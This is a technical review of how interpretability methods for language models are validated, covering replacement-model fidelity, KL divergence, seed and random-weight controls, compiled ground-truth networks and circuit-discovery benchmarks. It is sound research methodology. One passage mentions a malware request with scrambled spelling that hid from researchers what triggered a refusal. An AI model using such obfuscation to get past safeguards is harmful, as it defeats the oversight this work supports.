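In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a small 18-layer transformer. They replaced all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder's predictions and call the result a replacement model. The largest replacement model for the 18-layer transformer had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

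The prompts make this figure hard to generalise. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy tokens on which the two models would usually agree. On the other hand, Barez and colleagues point out that the test used short texts like those in the transcoder's training data, and that larger models and unusual prompts have had little testing.

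Newer figures depend just as much on the test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a 2026 study of how models handle stored information, reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) shows why such percentages need a baseline. It trains sparse adapters to make a base model's MLPs behave like those of a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Even without adapters, the base model chose the same token as the reasoning model 60.8% of the time, because many tokens are easy to predict. A hybrid that shared everything except the MLPs with the reasoning model agreed with it 71.5% of the time, so only agreement above that level can be attributed to the adapters.

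Reconstruction error can also differ between parts of one model. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1[dev], an image generator with separate activation streams for images and text. The normalised squared error was between 0.04 and 0.23 for the image stream and at most 0.029 for the text stream.

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting loss recovery, which compares the reconstruction with an ablation of the same activations:

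$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

A harsh ablation makes this score look better. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.2. If zeroing the activations gives a loss of 10, the recovery is 97.5%. If replacing them with their mean gives a loss of 3, the recovery is 80%, although the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2 in both cases. Reporting the three losses with the ratio lets readers see how much the choice of ablation affects the score.

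### Error terms

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the match exact. They run the original model, record the difference between the true and predicted MLP output at each layer and token, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors. The corrected model then has the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. This exact match is not evidence that the features explain the output, because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture.

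The corrected model can stop matching the original as soon as a researcher intervenes on it. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, so the error term is 2. If suppressing an earlier feature lowers the MLP's true output to 3 and the transcoder's prediction to 4, the corrected model still adds 2 and outputs 6, twice the true value.

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much an explanation relies on error terms with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt through features. In an example they consider representative, the score was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer. For some prompts, the explanation relies much more on error terms. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers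 couldn't trace what had triggered the model's refusal.

### Measuring the change in output

Counting how often the top token stays the same misses smaller changes. KL divergence compares all the probabilities. If the original model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the marked model gives it $q_i$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. If a marker moves the probabilities of two tokens from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is

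$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.108 - 0.086 = 0.022 \text{ nats}$$

The first token is still the more likely one, so counting changes in the top token would not detect the disturbance. A move from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) does change the top token, but its divergence is only 0.0008 nats. The divergence also depends slightly on the order of the distributions, and swapping them in the first example gives 0.023 nats.

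A divergence of 0.022 is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the divergence between two unmarked models that differ only in their random seed. An average can also hide damage to the capability under study. If a marker leaves the model's predictions unchanged on 99 of 100 tokens but causes a divergence of 1 nat on the other, a digit in a sum, the average is only 0.01 nats. Researchers should therefore measure divergence separately on prompts that require the capability.

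A marker can reconstruct activations more accurately and still disturb the model's output more. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and passed the result through a trained linear map. These pruned MLPs reconstructed the original MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but disturbed the model's output less, as measured by KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

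They trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence, which favours the neurons in their comparison because standard transcoder training rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparse features. Adding the same kind of map to the transcoders would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons themselves.

### Why equal outputs do not prove equal mechanisms

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods. To decide whether 3 + 4 is odd, one network could compute 7 and check its last digit, while another could check whether exactly one of the inputs is odd. Their answers would match for every pair of whole numbers, but only the first would need a component that holds the sum.

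*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation taken from a replacement model applies to the original only if the replacement is faithful, and that matching outputs don't establish this because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that 98.7% agreement rules out a poor decomposition as the reason a particular kind of circuit wasn't found in its smallest model. The transcoder could have predicted the right tokens using features that don't correspond to the model's own computation.

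Ameisen and colleagues give an example of how the mechanisms might differ. With the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders at each layer showed a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated one another. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1 that write directly to later layers. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model strengthens the signal step by step. In that case, an intervention halfway along the chain could affect the original model but have no counterpart in the replacement.

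Applying the same disturbance to both models is a stronger test than comparing their outputs. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the error-corrected replacement. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over later layers. They also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Short connections in such a graph are therefore better supported than long chains.

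Replacing only some layers is another useful test, because when every layer is replaced, later layers can correct errors made by earlier ones. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, the error in the activations stayed low without one part of the training objective, but the KL divergence rose substantially when adapter layers were combined with layers from the reasoning model, a problem that checking only the activations would have missed.

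Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the mechanism more directly by comparing a transcoder's Jacobian with that of the original MLP. A Jacobian describes how small changes in input change the output. On a scale where 1 means perfect alignment, a transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. The features that closely matched a single MLP neuron reached that score on their own, while the rest reached only 0.05. A feature without a close match may therefore have a clear description but not correspond to a step in the model's computation. The test covers only small changes, and they did not check whether larger interventions give the same result.

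Some transcoder features mark something the model uses for addition. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching those neurons in three published transcoders. Ablating these features' contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Among the features that write to the relevant part of the MLP's output, only these had strong effects.

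### A procedure for any marker

The following checks separate a marker's effect from ordinary variation between models. The second check applies only to markers that take part in training.

1. Run the same prompts with and without the marker. Compare the KL divergence, the top tokens and the accuracy.
2. Train an untagged twin, which has the same architecture, starting weights and data order but no marker. The twin shows what the model would have learned without it.
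3. Put a sham marker of the same kind and size on a randomly chosen component. For a tag, this means reserving the same number of neurons for a random selection of text.
4. Repeat the comparison with several random seeds.
5. Test the target capability and unrelated tasks in every version.

Suppose a researcher tags neurons for addition and tests the models before deleting anything. The accuracies below are invented.

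| Model | Addition (%) | Grammar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untagged twin | 80 | 90 |
| Model with a sham tag | 78 | 88 |
| Model with a tag for addition | 70 | 88 |

The sham tag lowers scores by 2 points on both tasks, so some of the drop comes from tagging in general. The tag for addition lowers scores by another 8 points, but only on addition. If untagged models with different seeds vary by 2 points, the general drop could be chance, but the extra drop on addition probably isn't.

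A tagged model and its twin can start from the same seed and still end training with different weights, even if the tag has no systematic effect, because a small early difference can grow. Repeating the whole comparison with other seeds shows whether the same difference recurs. With a probe behind a stop-gradient, if the software gives identical results on repeated runs, the model and its twin should have exactly the same weights.

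The number of unrelated tasks tested can also affect a component's specificity score. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and all the control behaviours. If ablating a component lowers the score on addition by 30 points and on each of five other tasks by 2, its specificity is 0.75. With 30 other tasks, each also falling by 2 points, its specificity would be 0.33, even though the component is no less specialised. Studies should therefore report the effect on each task as well as the combined score.

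### Which controls researchers use

Comparing outputs is the most common of these checks, although studies use different prompts and measures. Comparisons across seeds are less common. Barez and colleagues say that researchers often report too little about how reproducible their results are, partly because training can take a lot of compute. They estimate that training one set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-9B takes about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

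Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for the same layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its input and output directions both closely matched those of a feature in the other transcoder. About 30% of the features were shared when each transcoder had 32,000, but only about 2% when each had a million. The number of shared features rose from 9,800 to 22,000, and about half or more of them matched single neurons. A researcher who locates a capability in a feature that doesn't match a single neuron should check that the feature reappears with a new seed.

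Barez and colleagues also find that many studies lack adequate comparisons with simple baselines, such as random activations or single neurons. They recommend ablating random components of matched size. Several studies do this, including those by Bair and colleagues on attention heads and Masiak and colleagues on adapters. This tests whether the chosen location matters more than random ones, but because the ablation happens after training, it doesn't measure how adding an adapter or tag changed the model.

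Studies of tags come closer to using untagged twins. Cloud and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders with and without the extra penalties, while Shilov and colleagues compared their tagged models with filtered and unfiltered ones. Neither study's main comparisons include a sham tag for random text, so it is hard to tell whether the extra compute that Shilov and colleagues measured on general topics came from reserving weights at all or from reserving them for biology.

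## Testing a method on networks where the answer is known

Comparing a model with and without a marker can show that the marker did little harm, but not that a method has found the right components. In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which components those are. If two methods pick different heads for addition, a researcher can ablate each set and compare the damage, but self-repair can distort that comparison. To measure how often a method is wrong, researchers need a network in which they already know which components perform the task, usually because they built them in.

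### Precision and recall

When the right components are known, two numbers describe a method's mistakes:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct components returned}}{\text{all components returned}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct components returned}}{\text{all correct components}}$$

Suppose a network has 20 attention heads and uses heads 2, 5, 9 and 14 for addition. A method returns heads 2, 5, 9, 11 and 17. Three of those five are correct, so the precision is 0.6. The method found three of the four correct heads, so the recall is 0.75. Returning all 20 heads would raise the recall to 1 but lower the precision to 0.2, which is why researchers should report both. (The recall of Bair and colleagues' maths heads measures only agreement between two methods, which could both be wrong.)

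Many methods rank components instead of returning a fixed set. The AUROC summarises a ranking without a cutoff, but it can be high even when the top-ranked components are all wrong. Suppose 10 of a network's 1,000 connections are correct and a method ranks them 91st to 100th. Each correct connection ranks above 900 of the 990 incorrect ones, so the AUROC is 0.91, but a researcher who takes the top 90 gets no correct connections.

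### Compiling a program into a transformer

The most direct way to know how a network works is to write its weights by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates this by compiling short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to what attention heads and MLPs can do.

One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler works in six steps.

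1. It draws a graph of the program. Here the tokens feed a variable called is_x, which is 1 for an x and 0 for anything else, and is_x feeds the fraction.
2. It lists the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are fixed.
3. It translates each operation separately. Calculating is_x needs only one position at a time, so it becomes an MLP. Averaging is_x over earlier positions moves information between tokens, so it becomes an attention head.
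4. It assigns these pieces to layers in an order that respects the graph.
5. It gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, which no other variable can use.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The finished network has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the fraction. The network has two attention blocks and two MLPs because the two types must alternate. The first attention block and the last MLP do nothing, so a method that marks either of them is wrong.

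Compiled networks are much simpler than trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction, so there is no superposition. They also lack layer normalisation, which causes some of the self-repair in ordinary transformers. A method that fails on a compiled network has a serious problem, but one that succeeds may still fail on a trained model.

Lindner and colleagues made some of the networks less tidy by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary variables and put less important ones in superposition. However, compression doesn't change the network's structure, so a block that did nothing before still does nothing.

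### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) start with a compiled network and train a second, more ordinary one to work the same way. They assign each working head or MLP in the compiled network to a component of the new one, choosing the heads at random within the same layer. The new network has up to four heads per layer, so some heads have no assigned role.

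Training then rewards three things:

- The new network gives the right answers.
- Copying an assigned component's activation from another input changes the answer as the same swap would in the compiled network.
- Copying the activation of an unassigned component doesn't change the answer.

Earlier versions of this training lacked the third requirement. Suppose a single component should calculate $3x + 2$, and two unassigned components calculate $x$ and $-x$. If the network adds all three outputs, the unassigned components cancel and every answer is right. Swapping the assigned component also has the intended effect. But swapping only one of the unassigned components changes the answer, so the network doesn't follow the intended circuit. The third requirement penalises this arrangement.

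The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for the task with Mary and John. Their weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than compiled weights do. In 11 tasks, removing components that a search method had rejected also had an effect on accuracy more like the effect in ordinary networks.

Unassigned components can still add a constant to the output, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Zero ablation removes that constant, so a method based on it could mark an unassigned head if later layers rely on the constant. This would count as an error under the swap-based definition, because the known answer applies only to swaps.

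Gupta and colleagues found strong evidence on 16 of these networks (p ≈ 0.0004) that ACDC, the backward search from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, beats a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons on ordinary models had been unclear. Basic attribution patching did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, was a strong competitor to ACDC.

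Each network performs only one task, and Gupta and colleagues say this leaves too few features for superposition to appear. Researchers therefore can't use these networks to test whether a method separates addition from subtraction or grammar in a model that does all three.

### Writing text into chosen weights

A third approach makes a small, controlled addition to a real language model. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model memorised the sentence. They then ran five localisation methods on the altered model and the sentence, and measured how many of the chosen neurons each method recovered.

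| Method | How it scores a neuron |
|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learns a mask that keeps few neurons but preserves the text |
| Slimming | Also learns a mask, with a simpler penalty |
| Zero-Out | Removes one neuron at a time |
| Integrated gradients | Estimates the neuron's effect from gradients |
| Activations | Uses mainly the size of the neuron's activation |

All five methods did far better than random choice, and the two that learn masks did best. When the text was in 0.1% of the neurons and each method returned 0.5%, Hard Concrete's recall was above 80% in three of four models. Its precision couldn't exceed 20%, because it returned five times as many neurons as contained the text. A recall of 80% gives a precision of 16%, which in a model the size of GPT2-XL would mean about 250 correct neurons in a list of 1,500.

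The known answer isn't perfect here either. Some of the neurons that Chang and colleagues trained may not contribute to the memorised sentence, and a method that correctly leaves them out would score lower on recall.

Their second test used text that the models had memorised in ordinary training, such as poems and addresses. The right neurons for these texts are unknown, so Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons each method returned and measured the drop in accuracy on the target text and on other memorised texts. The table gives the results for GPT2-XL in percentage points.

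| Method | Target, 0.1% of neurons off | Other texts, 0.1% off | Target, 0.5% off | Other texts, 0.5% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.6 | 2.4 | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Slimming | 30.5 | 3.5 | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Zero-Out | 29.8 | 3.1 | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 25.8 | 2.2 | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Activations | 14.8 | 3.0 | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Chang and colleagues report that the two tests rank the methods consistently. The mask-learning methods led both tests, which is good evidence that they are better at finding neurons that matter for a text. The order of the other methods is less stable. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, integrated gradients erased more of the target than Zero-Out did.

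The agreement also applies only to erasing the target. Integrated gradients did the least damage to other texts but erased less, so a fairer comparison would match the methods on how much they erase. In Pythia-6.9B, turning off 0.1% of neurons with Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other texts. Integrated gradients needed 0.5% of neurons off to lower accuracy by 32.3 and 4.9 points, so the two methods were about equally specific. In Pythia-2.8B, the same comparison favours integrated gradients.

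Switching off the neurons for one address often damaged the model's recall of other addresses. Either the method returned too many neurons, or the model uses the same neurons for similar texts. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could write several addresses into separate sets of neurons and test whether the method recovers each set. The results would still concern memorised text, which may be easier to find than a skill that works on new inputs.

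### A benchmark for comparing methods

Researchers used to test new methods on different tasks and score them differently, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) set common tasks: the Mary and John task, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. It used four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and one network trained to follow a known circuit for the first task.

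In the first part of the benchmark, a method has to rank the connections between components. The researchers keep the top-ranked connections, replace everything else with activations from a second prompt, and calculate

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where $m$ measures the preference for the right answer over the second prompt's answer. They repeat this for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and plot $f$ against size. One score, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. The other, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. A method whose circuits always match the full model scores 1 and 0. If leaving out harmful components made $f$ equal to 1.4 at every size, the performance ratio would improve to 1.4, but the distance would worsen to 0.4.

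The table gives the distance for three tasks, where lower is better, and the AUROC on the known circuit, where higher is better.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
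| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

The information flow routes method keeps a connection if one component's output resembles the next one's input, and it does not intervene on the model. One version of integrated gradients varies the model's inputs, and the other varies its activations.

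Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients over the inputs works best on average. Its lead over ordinary attribution patching is small or absent when measured by distance, but larger when measured by performance ratio (0.99 against 0.55 on Llama's arithmetic). Whole components do poorly partly because the scoring counts keeping a component as keeping all its outgoing connections.

The first column ranks the methods differently from the others. Information flow routes recovered the known circuit as well as the overall winner did, but their circuits reproduced GPT-2's behaviour far less well. Exact patching came closest to GPT-2's behaviour, but did worse than a random ranking at recovering the known circuit for the same task. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because it was slow, so they could only run it on fewer examples. It also tests one connection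 at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

Reproducing a model's behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to whether a method has found the right connections. One known circuit is not enough to settle this. The random ranking also scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests that small differences in that column are noise.

### Looking for the carried one

The second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular quantity inside the model, such as the 1 carried when adding 17 and 25. The researchers take the features that supposedly hold the carry and replace their values with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If these features do hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

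The best method was distributed alignment search, which trains directions to produce the intended change. Averaged over layers, it scored 54% for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 35% for replacing the whole activation. In Gemma-2-2B, the methods did no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues say the models may not use a carry at all, or may represent it nonlinearly, so a low score doesn't show whether the method is bad or the hypothesis is wrong. Testing the methods on a network compiled to carry the one would distinguish these possibilities.

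The methods did better on the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. In Llama, distributed alignment search scored 77%, selected entries of the original activation scored 66%, and selected features from a sparse autoencoder scored 58%. Across the tasks, sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than the original entries, which agrees with the probing results of Kantamneni and colleagues.

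### Later results on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Averaging the rankings of four methods gave the best performance ratios. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, the average scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over the inputs and 2.30 for exact patching. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, its lead was negligible, at 1.19 against 1.16.

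Another team resampled the training examples and dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples. This gave some of the lowest distances, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. That result contradicts Arad and colleagues' description of all the entries as better than or comparable to the strongest existing methods, though they are right that there was no clear winner. None of the entries has a score on the known circuit, so the competition shows which methods match a model's behaviour better, but not whether they find the right connections more often.

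One team entered the second part and added nonlinear steps to the training of distributed alignment search. In Llama, the score rose from 58% to 70% for the country a city belongs to, but stayed about the same for the carry, at 53%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough nonlinear method might find any variable, including one the model doesn't have, and ask for more controls.

### The random-weight control

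A network with random weights can serve as a control because it has learned nothing. If a method finds equally convincing structure in it, the method's result on the trained network is not evidence of a learned capability.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper repeats the exercise by running 300 film-review sentences through a randomised BERT. Many activations correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted the label better than chance.

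Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations. The probe's success is harder to attribute to chance, because even random weights give different words different activations, and a probe can learn from these which words appear in good reviews. The probe's performance therefore has to be compared with that of the same probe on randomised networks rather than with guessing.

The paper recommends a simple test. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies. If $k$ of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

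$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 copies scores as high, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, $p$ is 2/21, or about 0.095. The test needs no further training, and researchers can make it more specific by randomising only one block or by using a checkpoint from early in training.

A better result on the trained network than on the random copies shows that training made a difference, but not that the method found the right component. Training might have made a property easier to read everywhere, for example. The control is also of little use for an ablation that measures lost accuracy, because a random network can't do sums in the first place. It suits probes, sparse autoencoders and trained directions better. Makelov and colleagues used a version of this control when they found an effective patching direction in an MLP with random weights.

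### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even in a trained network, more than one explanation may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and calculated XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

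They first listed every part of the network that could calculate XOR on its own. Many parts did so without error, and for each one, several descriptions of what its neurons calculate fit the activations. They then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched their steps. A network could calculate XOR as "at least one input, but not both", for instance, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both candidates passed every swapping test, each in several places.

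Redundancy is one reason this can happen. If neurons $u$ and $v$ both calculate XOR and either is enough to produce the output, each forms a correct circuit without the other. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size. As with backup heads, ablating both together would reveal the redundancy.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so different circuits can easily give the same outputs on all of them. A circuit for addition has to be right on many thousands of prompts, which should rule out more candidates. But this wouldn't rule out redundant circuits, and the backup heads in GPT-2 show that language models have some redundancy. Nobody can list every circuit in a large model, so the number of competing explanations is unknown.

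Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. Whether that is enough depends on how the explanation will be used. Someone can monitor the XOR network by reading either $u$ or $v$, but to remove XOR they have to know about both, because deleting $u$ leaves the answers unchanged. Similarly, a developer who deletes one circuit for a dangerous skill could leave the skill intact if another circuit also produces it.

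*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that different purposes call for different explanations, but argues that researchers must state their purpose and report every explanation that fits it equally well. Running fewer tests on the network can't make the explanation unique, because any explanation that passes the full set of tests also passes a subset of them. The paper also asks researchers to report the best explanation's remaining error, the variation between seeds and datasets, and the result on randomised networks.

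To support a claim about five maths heads, a researcher could run the search many times on resampled questions and report the share of runs in which each head appears. If ablating another set of five heads does as much damage, the researcher should report that set too and ablate both sets together. Readers could use the method's precision and recall on a network with a known circuit to estimate how many of the five heads were wrongly identified, provided that network is similar enough to the model under study.
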